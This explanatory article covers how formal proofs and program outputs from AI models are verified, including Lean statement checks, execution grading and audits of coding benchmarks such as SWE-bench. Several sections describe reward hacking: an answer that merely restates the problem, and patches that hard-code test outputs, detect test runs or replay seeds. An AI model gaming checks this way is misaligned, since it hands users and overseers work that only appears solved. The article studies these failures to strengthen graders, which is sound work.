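Isolation also helps stop a submission from replacing the statement with an easier one. According to Reservoir's *lean eval*, Lean's own benchmark keeps the statement in a trusted file, and the solver writes the proof in another. Another tool, described in Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, compares a submission with a target file. SafeVerify works on files that Lean has already compiled, so its developers recommend compiling the submission in a sandbox first.

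A second kernel helps only if it does not share the first one's bugs. Lean's Kernel Arena tests checkers with 140 files they should accept and 97 they should reject. The tests have gaps. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, a developer of the tests invites readers to find holes in them and mentions that an update caused another checker, lean4lean, to decline some tests. These precautions are worthwhile for important results, but the failures described above arose in tactics, the compiler and the translation of problems, where a second kernel gives little protection.

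### Answers that restate the problem

Many problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. If the formal statement already contains the answer, the model only has to prove it. To make the model find the answer, the person who sets the task can leave it blank. For "find all real *x* for which *x*² = 4", the model must then supply a set and prove that it contains exactly the real numbers whose square is 4.

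When a problem asks for the set of all numbers whose square is 4, the expected answer is {−2, 2}. But Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* that the model could also supply {*x* | *x*² = 4}, which only restates the problem. The proof is immediate and the kernel accepts it, so a policy rewarded for such proofs can earn the reward without solving the equation.

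Axiom Math's checker accepts any answer with a valid proof. According to its documentation, the challenge is usually to find a "closed-form solution", and what counts as one is perhaps a philosophical question that Lean cannot settle.

One remedy is to compare the model's answer with a reference answer. The comparison has to cover the answer's form as well as its value, because {*x* | *x*² = 4} is the same set as {−2, 2} but leaves the equation unsolved.

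Another remedy is to restrict the form of the answer. Lin and colleagues give their prover several candidate answers from another model. The prover may propose a new answer only if all the candidates are integers or finite decimals, and the new answer must be one too. Requiring only the right type would not be enough, because in Euler's problem a model could define its answer as "the smallest positive *n* for which *n*² + *n* + 41 is not prime", which has the type of a natural number in Lean. Under the rule, the model must write 40. The rule works well for numbers but excludes problems whose answer is a formula or a set. For those, the person who sets the task could specify in advance which operations the answer may use.

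Lin and colleagues also use answers to find faulty statements. If a problem has only one answer but the prover can prove two, the formal statement must be wrong. In one of their examples, some children share 12 sweets and each gets four, so there are three children. The formal statement required only that the number of children divide 12, so the prover could prove both 3 and 6. On 626 problems, the test found faults in 1.8% of the statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol and in at least 6.1% of those written by smaller open models. The true shares are probably higher, because the test misses any faulty statement with only one provable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

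### A valid proof of an easier problem

In 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal statement of Problem 124, an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Boris Alexeev had set up a process in which ChatGPT explained existing proofs of Erdős's problems and Aristotle formalised them, but Aristotle proved this statement on its own. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the statement was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

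The problem is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of distinct powers of certain given numbers. Aristotle proved a version that allows the zeroth power, 1, as a term, which makes the sums easier to form. The proof was valid but did not settle the harder version. The same project exposed other mistranslations, including a missing hypothesis in Problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in Problem 480. An unexpectedly short proof of a famous problem is therefore a good reason to reread the formal statement.

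With research results, the risk is often in the theorem's assumptions. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) proves part of a conjecture that certain curved spaces all belong to a known list. The Lean version has about 240,000 lines and depends only on the three standard axioms. However, the theorem also takes up to 17 results from earlier papers as hypotheses, because Mathlib lacks the geometry needed to prove them. These hypotheses do not appear in the list of axioms. If one of them is false as formalised, the theorem is vacuous.

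The result would also be vacuous if no space satisfied the project's definitions. The researchers have not yet constructed a formal example of a space that does, and they consider this one of the most important next steps. The project has around 500 definitions beyond those in Mathlib, and the researchers estimate that 40 to 50 of them would take significant work to check.

When the project still relied on 48 results from the literature, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours looking for a contradiction or a false assumption. It found two wrong results. They had translated one correctly, but the published paper contained an error, and they had mistranslated the other. They corrected both and later proved most of the 48 in Lean. They regard the Lean version as strong evidence for what they added to the literature, but not as a replacement for their own checking.

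### Testing whether the statement is right

Mei and Douglas combine several tests of a statement. One language model compares the Lean statement with the original. Another translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and a judge compares the two English versions. A program also evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. After a proof is found, another program replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and compiles the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. This test caught the impossible list of zeros, but it can miss a vacuous theorem whose proof doesn't use the contradiction.

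When GPT-5.5 judged ProofNet statements on its own, 26 of the 176 it accepted (15%) had been labelled wrong. The combined tests reduced this to 14 of 153 (9%), but they also flagged 15% of the correct statements. On Mei and Douglas's own collection, the combined tests reduced the share of wrong statements among those accepted from 16% to 5%, but flagged 45% of the correct ones. The numerical test is particularly valuable because it finds errors that language models miss. In a collection of graduate-level problems, it flagged 41 statements that had been labelled correct, and expert review found defects in all of them.

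Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *FYAN* that false alarms matter less than missed errors. A false alarm leads to another round of translation, whereas later theorems may build on a wrong statement without anyone noticing. In their method, a language model pairs each object, hypothesis and claim in the source with its counterpart in Lean and describes how they differ. A fixed program then grades the whole statement by its worst match, so a forgotten hypothesis lowers the grade even if everything else matches well.

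The researchers tested this on 300 statements, half of which experts had labelled as consistent with their sources. They then rechecked the labels and reclassified 56 of the 150 statements labelled consistent as inconsistent. Measured against the revised labels, their method caught 78% of the inconsistent statements, while the same language model judging directly caught 64%. The researchers revised the labels themselves, so the comparison may favour their method. Even so, the number of revisions suggests that one expert reading is not always enough.

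### Accepting a proof

Anyone who wants to rely on a formal proof as the answer to a question can check it as follows:

1. Fix the formal statement before the search begins and keep it in a file that the model cannot change. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend marking open statements with the keyword `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`, so that no proof can cite them as established facts.
2. Compile the submission in a sandbox, with a recorded and up-to-date version of Lean and Mathlib. Then confirm that the theorem it proves is the one in the trusted file.
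3. List the axioms and permit only the three standard ones. Replay the exported proof through the kernel in a separate process, and through a second kernel if the result is important.
4. Test for vacuity. Try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, and construct at least one example that satisfies all of them. Replace the conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and make sure that the proof no longer compiles.
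5. Try small cases, including 0 and 1, and compare the results with the original question. Check every subtraction, division and square root for inputs on which Lean's conventions differ from ordinary mathematics.
6. If the task was to find an answer, check that the answer has the required form and does not repeat the condition in the question.
7. Have someone who knows both the subject and Lean read the statement beside the original question, along with every new definition and every result that the theorem assumes. This reader should account for each hypothesis and each part of the question, preferably before seeing the proof. For an important result, a second person should do the same independently.

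## Running a submitted program: what an execution can prove

A grader can check a program by running it and looking at the result, without a formal statement or a proof, but a single run establishes very little. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) expresses the result of a run as a relation in which a program *P*, given an input *u*, returns an output *v* within *s* steps. A machine can check any such statement by running *P* for *s* steps, whether a person or a language model wrote *P*. Depending on the task, many such runs may only sample the program's behaviour, or they may prove a mathematical claim outright.

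### Setting up the run

Submitted code can delete files, fill the memory or run forever, so a grader has to prepare the run before starting it:

1. Isolate the program in a sandbox that limits which files, network connections and other processes it can reach.
2. Fix the environment. Record the versions of the language, compiler and libraries, and set the seed of any random number generator, so that a second run gives the same result.
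3. Set limits on running time, memory and the length of the output.
4. Run the program on one input. Save its output, its error messages and its exit status, a number that shows whether the program ended normally.
5. Compare the output with the expected one. If a task has several correct outputs, run a checker, a program that tests whether the output has the required properties.
6. Record the outcome as a pass, a wrong output, a crash, an exceeded time limit, an exceeded memory limit or a fault in the grading system. Then repeat with the next input.

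A checker is often the only practical choice. Suppose a program must order jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that *n* jobs can have up to *n*! valid orders. Ten unrelated jobs have 3,628,800. Listing them all would be impractical, but a checker only has to confirm that the output contains every job once and that no job comes before one it depends on.

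Crashes and timeouts need their own labels because their cause may lie outside the program. A correct program crashes if the sandbox lacks a library it needs. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates a valid negative verdict from a failed attempt at verification. A grader can often tell the two apart by running a known correct solution under the same conditions. If that also crashes, the problem is in the setup. Setup details can change verdicts, so Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) reproduced the Windows compiler setup of Codeforces, a competition site, before judging submissions in *CodeHacker*.

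### Five passing tests and a broken function

This Python function is supposed to sort a list of numbers:

```python
def sort_list(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

The function passes a suite of five tests with the inputs [], [7], [2, 1], [3, 1, 2] and [5, −1, 4, 0]. But `set` removes repeated numbers, so for [2, 1, 2] the function returns [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2].

More tests of the wrong kind would not help much. If each test is a random list of five numbers between 1 and one million, about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat, and a thousand such tests would miss the bug 99% of the time. By contrast, only 40 lists of up to three numbers use just 1, 2 and 3, and 24 of them contain a repeat. Large inputs are still necessary to expose slow programs and numerical overflow. *AutoCode*, a system in which language models write tests for competition problems, uses both exhaustive tests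 of small inputs and tests with random and extreme inputs. When *AutoCode* (2025) left out the exhaustive tests, the share of wrong programs that passed rose to 1.7%. When it left out the random and extreme ones instead, the share rose to 1.6%.

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One failed test shows that a program is wrong, provided the test itself is right. A program that passes every test could still fail on an untried input, unless it has so few possible inputs that a grader can try them all, which is rare. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 10²² years.

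### Checking a witness

Some claims need only one successful check. Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2^*n*) + 1 is prime. For *n* = 5 this gives 4,294,967,297. If a model outputs the factors 641 and 6,700,417, a program can multiply them and confirm that the product is right and that neither factor is 1. This proves that the number is composite and refutes Fermat's claim. The two factors are a witness, and the proof holds whether the model calculated, remembered or guessed them.

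The checker still has to be correct. Suppose it stores whole numbers in 32 bits and drops any higher bits. It then stores 4,294,967,297, which is 2³² + 1, as 1. It also stores the product 3 × 2,863,311,531, which is 2 × 2³² + 1, as 1. It would therefore accept 3 as a factor of 4,294,967,297, although dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2.

When a checker rejects a witness, such as a counterexample, the claim remains open because another witness might work. Akhtar (2026), in *CLAIMSCOPE*, had an 8-billion-parameter model judge 72 mathematical claims, 39 of them false, and give a counterexample for each claim it considered false. One false claim gave a formula for a quantity that changes step by step. In the counterexample, the quantity starts at 1 and at each step doubles and then gains 1. After two steps it is 7, but the formula gives 10. A checker recalculated such values instead of relying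 on those the model reported. It verified 15 counterexamples from the model's first drafts, all to false claims. Another 29 failed to refute their claims, of which 14 were true and 15 false, so these rejections gave almost no evidence about whether a claim was true.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, used checks of this kind to make mathematical discoveries. Language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs the program and scores the object it constructs, and the models then build on the best programs. One result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The best known arrangement in 11 dimensions had 592 balls until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

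The witness is a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates. The checker confirms that the distance between any two points is at least as great as the distance from the centre to any point. In the triangle formed by the centre and two of the points, the side between the points is then at least as long as either of the other two, so the angle at the centre is at least 60°. Two balls that touch the central ball in those directions therefore don't overlap. The checker compares squared distances for all 175,528 pairs, and these are whole numbers, so there is no rounding error. The check proves that 593 balls fit, but it doesn't rule out 594, because that would require a proof about every possible arrangement.

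### Searching every case

A program can prove a claim about every case if there are few enough cases to try. One such claim is that any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Six people form 15 pairs, and each pair either know each other or don't, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 cases. Each case has 20 groups of three to check. If the program finds three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers in every case, the claim is true. It then also holds for larger gatherings, since they contain six people.

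The claim is false for five people, and one counterexample proves it. Five people sit at a round table, and each knows only the two people beside them.

Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible. A group must have at least 18 people to guarantee four mutual acquaintances or four mutual strangers. Those 18 people form 153 pairs, each either acquaintances or strangers, which gives more than 10⁴⁶ cases. A proof therefore needs an argument that rules out many cases at once.

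The six-person search proves the claim only if the program covers every case and tests each one correctly. A search that stops early because of a bug may print the same "no exceptions found" as a complete one, so the program should also report how many cases it examined, which here must be 32,768. The grader can then run the same code on five people, where it should find exactly 12 exceptions among 1,024 cases. These checks catch many mistakes, but they don't prove the code correct.

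### The program and the question

A model can answer a word problem by writing a program and reporting what it prints. Suppose the question is how many ways there are to pay five cents with coins of one, two and five cents. A program that counts collections of coins prints 4. A program that counts the orders in which someone could put the coins down prints 9, because two two-cent coins and a one-cent coin can be ordered in three ways, and one two-cent coin and three one-cent coins can be ordered in four.

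Both programs run correctly and search every case. Each proves how many objects of a certain kind exist, but neither shows which kind the question meant. Most people would say 4, and they judge that by reading the question, as someone translating a problem into Lean also has to do. Writing code removes many arithmetic errors but leaves errors of interpretation. A second program that uses a different method can expose a coding mistake, but if the same model writes both, it may misread the question in the same way twice.

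### Rounding, randomness and time

Most programming languages store decimals in binary with limited precision, and 0.1 has no exact binary form. In Python, adding ten copies of 0.1 one at a time gives 0.9999999999999999. A loop that adds 0.1 until the total equals 1 will never stop, and a search that tests for exact equality may miss a solution. Akhtar therefore used exact fractions to check claims about matrices and recurrences. For claims about training algorithms, which involve square roots, the checker used a small tolerance. A difference far larger than any possible rounding error still refutes an equation.

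A program that uses randomness can pass its tests by luck. If it goes wrong on 1% of its runs, it will still pass 100 runs in a row about 37% of the time. Fixing the seed makes the verdict repeatable, but that seed may be a lucky one, so a grader should use several seeds and record them. A randomised check can still give very strong evidence. In the Miller–Rabin test for primes, an odd composite number has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so it passes 20 independent rounds less than once in a trillion attempts.

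Time limits also affect what a verdict means. A sorting function that compares every pair needs about five billion comparisons for 100,000 numbers, while a good method needs fewer than two million. In a competition the slow function should fail, because speed is part of the task. If the task only requires a correct result, a timeout should count as no verdict. If the machine was overloaded, the grader should run the program again.

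### Why no grader can judge every program

Graders need time limits because, as Turing proved, no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. A program still running after ten seconds might finish in another second, in a year or never.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much broader result about properties of what a program computes, such as "sorts every list correctly". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. The result does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length.

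If a grader could always decide whether a submission sorts every list correctly, it could also decide whether any program *M* stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. We could give the grader a submission that first runs *M* and then sorts its list by a correct method. That submission sorts every list if *M* stops and never returns anything if *M* runs forever, so the grader's verdict would reveal whether *M* stops.

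Rice's theorem rules out a method that can decide whether any given program is correct. A grader can still decide whether a program sorts every list of up to three whole numbers from 1 to 3, taking at most a second on each, since that takes only 40 runs. Some programs come with a proof that covers all inputs. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, requires such a proof and so fails a correct program whose proof is incomplete.

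### What HumanEval's tests missed

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a small test suite can miss. The researchers started with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with an average of fewer than ten tests each. They had ChatGPT write about 30 new inputs for each task, then made small automatic changes to these to produce many more. They discarded inputs that broke the task's conditions and took the expected outputs from reference solutions that they had rewritten. The result, HumanEval+, has about 764 tests per task.

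GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% because the new tests rejected about 20 of the 145 programs that the original tests had accepted. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the new ones.

One of ChatGPT's wrong programs was meant to return the elements that two lists have in common, in ascending order. It sorted the common elements but then passed them through a `set`, which doesn't keep their order. The program passed HumanEval's original tests because Python happens to return the elements in ascending order for those lists. It failed on a new test where the common elements were 1, 6 and 8, which Python returns as 8, 1, 6.

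Most of the 764 tests are unnecessary. Liu and colleagues selected much smaller suites by several criteria, always keeping the original tests:

| Test suite | Tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Chosen to run every branch that the full suite runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Chosen to catch small bugs planted in the reference solution | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Chosen to catch wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
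| All three criteria | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764 | 76.2% |

High test coverage is weak evidence that a program is correct. The faulty `sort_list` has no branches, so any test runs all of its code. Tests chosen to catch real mistakes did much better, probably because language models tend to make similar mistakes.

Such differences also affect pass@*k*, a common measure of how often at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the usual estimate. If *c* of *n* samples pass, pass@*k* for that task is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With 10 samples of which 3 pass, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. If one of the three is a false positive, the corrected estimate is 1 − 28/45, or about 38%.

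A larger suite can also reject correct programs, especially if its expected outputs come from a faulty reference. Of the 18 faulty reference solutions that Liu and colleagues found in HumanEval, ten had wrong logic, five failed on unusual inputs and three were too slow. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected the 31st of every month because a pair of brackets was missing, and none of the original tests exposed this. If someone had added a test for 12-31-1999 and taken the expected output from that reference, every correct program would have failed it.

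Correct programs can also fail extended tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, another collection of short Python tasks. The study examined programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and found that only about half of them were wrong.

### Generated tests for competition problems

Competition sites publish problems and submissions but usually keep their tests secret, so developers of training collections have to generate their own. CodeContests, a large collection, did this by altering existing inputs. Wang and colleagues found that only 67.1% of its 1.18 million generated tests were valid under the rules of their problems. A correct program may crash or give a meaningless answer on an input that the rules exclude, such as a set of jobs that depend on one another in a circle. Wang and colleagues also report that experts made this mistake at the 2007 world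 finals of the ICPC, a university competition, where one problem had an incorrect test.

To fix this, they have a language model write two programs for each problem, a generator that produces inputs and a validator that checks them against the problem's rules. The validator reports any violation so that the model can correct the generator. They then run a known correct solution on the inputs to get the expected outputs.

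Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, went further and ran the tests on submissions already known to be correct or wrong. A language model used the errors to improve the generator, for up to three rounds. The researchers then compared several test collections, including HardTests, which concentrates on difficult cases, on about 11 million submissions:

| Test collection | Tests per problem | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
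|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| CodeContests+, smallest version | 25 | 14.3% | 14.0% |
| CodeContests+, largest version | 97 | 16.2% | 10.7% |
| HardTests | not given | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| CodeContests-O | 40 | 10.6% | 9.1% |

A program has to pass every test, so adding a test can increase the number of rejections but never reduce it. If the new test is faulty, some of the added rejections will be mistakes. If each test wrongly rejected one correct program in a thousand, independently of the others, a suite of 100 tests would reject nearly 10% of correct programs. This explains how the largest version of CodeContests+ can accept fewer wrong programs than the smallest but also reject more correct ones. The figures for CodeContests-O may be too favorable, because its developers improved the tests using submissions from the same collection used to evaluate them.

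These rates depend heavily on how researchers select submissions and compare outputs. Wang and colleagues found that CodeContests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions on more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems. That implies an average false negative rate of at least 35% across problems, compared with 14.8% in the table. Cai and colleagues had discarded submissions that failed the public tests and used checkers that allow several correct outputs, which probably explains much of the gap.

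Measurements by Shi and colleagues also suggest that invalid inputs and poor checkers cause many false negatives. After they removed invalid inputs and improved the checkers, HardTests rejected only 1.7% of correct programs on 1,000 ordinary problems and 13.4% on 1,000 problems that need a special checker.

They then used a language model agent to look for false positives. The agent reads a wrong program that existing tests accept and searches for a valid input on which the program fails. Adding these inputs to CodeContests+ reduced the share of wrong programs accepted on ordinary problems from 14.3% to 3.7%. The share of correct programs rejected barely changed, from 4.0% to 4.1%. The agent chose its inputs to make wrong programs from this collection fail, so the improvement on new programs may be smaller.

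Stronger tests lowered newer models' scores much less than HumanEval+ had lowered GPT-4's. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its previously accepted programs failed the new tests. Qwen3-32B's score without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its previously accepted programs failed. The original tests here were already stronger than HumanEval's, so the smaller drops don't show that newer models make fewer subtle mistakes.

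*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from leading competitions, has tests that accept all the correct submissions its developers collected and reject all the wrong ones. A program with a new kind of mistake could still pass, because those submissions are only a sample.

### Who supplies the check

In principle, execution can check outputs for any task where somebody can write a program to distinguish good outputs from bad ones. The outputs can be code, but also timetables, chess moves or lists of points in 11 dimensions. In practice, the method works only for tasks where somebody has written that program.

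Good checks are scarce even for programming. For *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) selected reliable problems from CodeContests+ by keeping only those with at least five tests, a time limit of at most three seconds, and tests that accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. This left 4,903 of the 11,690 problems.

Some checks are as hard to write as a solution. A checker that tests whether two networks have the same structure, for example, must itself solve a difficult problem. Shi and colleagues had experts write or repair a validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for the hardest problems. For other tasks, such as creative writing, nobody knows how to write a program that recognises a good result. Yang and colleagues note that several outcomes may be acceptable in such tasks, depending on context and preference.

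Language models can write some of the missing checks. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts from outputs already labelled, for example, as "correct" or "incorrect". A model writes candidate checks in Python, and a search selects a small set that together match the labels as closely as possible. The selected checks give the same verdict every time, and people can read them. However, somebody still has to supply the labels, and a check that fits the labelled outputs may fail on new ones.

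## When a program passes without solving the task

A wrong program can pass because the tests miss a requirement, or because the model that wrote it exploited the tests or the grader. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, treats the first, passive fault separately from the second, active one. They need different remedies, because adding tests can cover a missed requirement but does little against a model that can look up the solution or alter the grader.

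### Tests borrowed from real projects

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Its tasks are issues (bug reports and feature requests) that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The model is given the issue and the code from before the fix, and submits a patch, a set of changes to that code. The developers' own fix is called the gold patch. The grader then runs hidden tests. The model's patch must pass the tests that failed before the developers' fix, without breaking those that already passed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experts reviewed 1,699 of these tasks, and OpenAI released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

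The projects' developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to anticipate every wrong one. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how easily a wrong patch can pass such tests. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan gave a language model the issue, the tests that the fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. The model then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

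Rajan ran the patches that the model was confident about, and discarded any accepted patch that merely copied the gold patch. For the others, a second model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the gold patch. The November 2026 version of the paper gives these shares of tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour:

| Attacking model | Different on any input tried | Different on a case the issue states |
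|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so these rates depend on the attacker as much as on the benchmark. The attacker in the last row is most like a policy in training because neither sees the gold patch, although the policy usually doesn't see the hidden tests.

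When Sonnet 5.5 did not see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 accepted patches still matched it. The model may have memorized the gold patch, or that patch may have been the shortest way to pass. An audit that counts every accepted patch from an attacker as wrong therefore overstates the problem. The paper's first version counted patches this way and reported 28.6%, which some later work may still cite. For three of the 14 tasks it classed as exploitable, the only accepted patch was the gold patch.

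### Different behaviour and wrong behaviour

A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be a valid fix. In one task, the issue describes a function that should return an empty result when the caller passes an empty list of fields. The gold patch does this for any empty collection, while one accepted patch does it only for an empty list. The issue mentions only the list, so the narrower patch still resolves it.

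Other accepted patches are wrong. One returned a fixed value from the test for every input, and another applied the fix only when it detected that particular tests were running. Rajan read all 20 accepted patches by Sonnet 4 that were not copies of the gold patch. Counting only the tasks with a patch that Rajan judged to be a real exploit lowers the rate from 22.4% to 16.3%. Nobody read the 179 differing patches by Sonnet 5.5, so the best strict figure for that model is 21.8%, the share of tasks with a difference on a case stated in the issue.

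The scripts can also miss differences, since they test at most a dozen inputs. The sample of 49 tasks comes from only two of the 12 projects. Even if it were random, finding 11 exploitable tasks would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 36%.

### Wrong patches in training data and on leaderboards

An attacker is trying to write wrong patches, so its success rate doesn't show how often ordinary attempts are wrong. To find that out, Rajan examined data from SWE-smith, which released 5,016 records of an agent's work, each ending in a patch that had passed its tests. SWE-smith had used these records to train its coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of 873 accepted patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the gold patch on a case the issue described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these 169 patches and judged 60 to be wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

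A second model also labelled 56 of the 60 as wrong, along with 32 others, so the rate is 6.4% counting only patches that both models labelled as wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did. No person labelled any of these cases. The sample left out patches identical to the gold patch, about 7% of the total, so the rates among all accepted patches would be slightly lower.

Some of the wrong patches fitted the tests closely, including one that detected a test's random seeds and returned stored answers. Others look like ordinary mistakes that no test covered, such as a login component that no longer required a secure connection. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did.

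The same procedure gave lower rates for two other training sets, judging 5.4% of 485 accepted patches wrong in R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. For two of the nine wrong patches in Open-SWE-Traces, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same set of changes, so a patch that ignored the issue received the full reward.

Estimates for leaderboards differ much more. *TestJack* (2026) audits accepted patches by writing new tests from the task's requirements. It keeps only the tests that the reference solution passes, and reviews each failure. It refuted 1,545 of 4,487 accepted attempts (34.4%) on five coding benchmarks. Rajan reports that TestJack refuted 43.5% on DeepSWE, one of the five. In a separate audit of DeepSWE, Rajan judged only 12 of 1,344 accepted patches (0.9%) to be wrong.

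The two audits covered different models and attempts, but their different standards of proof probably explain more of the gap between their results. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) gave a different result on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to TestJack's rate. Two model reviewers both considered 47 of those patches wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12 of the 47 as wrong, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes the confirmed rate, 0.9% of all patches, as a lower bound. Comparing the audits' percentages therefore requires knowing what each one counts as an error.

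It's also hard to tell from scores whether weak tests help models. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit was 28.6 points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap arose because the exploitable tasks were all passable, while some of the others were not. When Rajan compared them only with other passable tasks and pooled three runs, a smaller gap remained, which chance would produce about once in 70 trials.

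### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI found the opposite error when it examined SWE-bench Verified. It selected 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The share could be very different among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed.

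The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task for the tool pylint, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that isn't named in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests run.

Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description. One task concerns a function that should find all solutions of *x*^*n* = *a* modulo *p*. For *n* = 5, *a* = 289 and *p* = 17, it omitted *x* = 0, which is a solution because 289 is a multiple of 17. The developers fixed two other problems in the same change, and the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the problem described fails.

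A model that remembers the published solution can pass tests that would reject other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't specify, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the published solution or exact details of the description for some tasks.

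OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken.

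Weak tests let incomplete fixes pass, so these faults are not all false negatives. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Most of the other faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

The benchmark's developers then repaired it. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the project, with help from language models. They changed 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642:

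| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grader or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks in the table, 66% of the original benchmark, include every task with a change to its own files. Many of these changes only restricted the grader to the relevant tests so that it would not run out of time or memory, so the 66% doesn't measure how many tasks were graded incorrectly.

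The engineers repaired instructions and left the hidden tests almost untouched. One task asked for a scanner that lists installed applications. If an application's name was unreadable, the instructions implied that the scanner should report `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No model had passed this task until the engineers added a sentence about removing the `.app` ending, after which all five systems compared passed. To check that the revised instructions were sufficient, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch solved the task from the new text. The revision went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

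After the repair, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the tasks, and every task was passed by at least one of the leading systems. These results support the claim that correct solutions can now pass, but they don't show that every accepted patch is correct. Some models may also have seen the published fixes in training. By the table's categories, 403 of the 480 changed tasks had faults that make correct solutions fail, while only 34 had tests that missed part of the change. The engineers removed 33 of those 34 tasks and wrote no new tests for any of them.

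Rajan attacked the repaired version and found an exploit for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. In one task, a program that should rewrite any database query contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Each of the 23 exploits fails an additional test that the gold patch passes. For another 35 tasks, the tests accepted patches, but the audit could not determine whether those patches were correct.

### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

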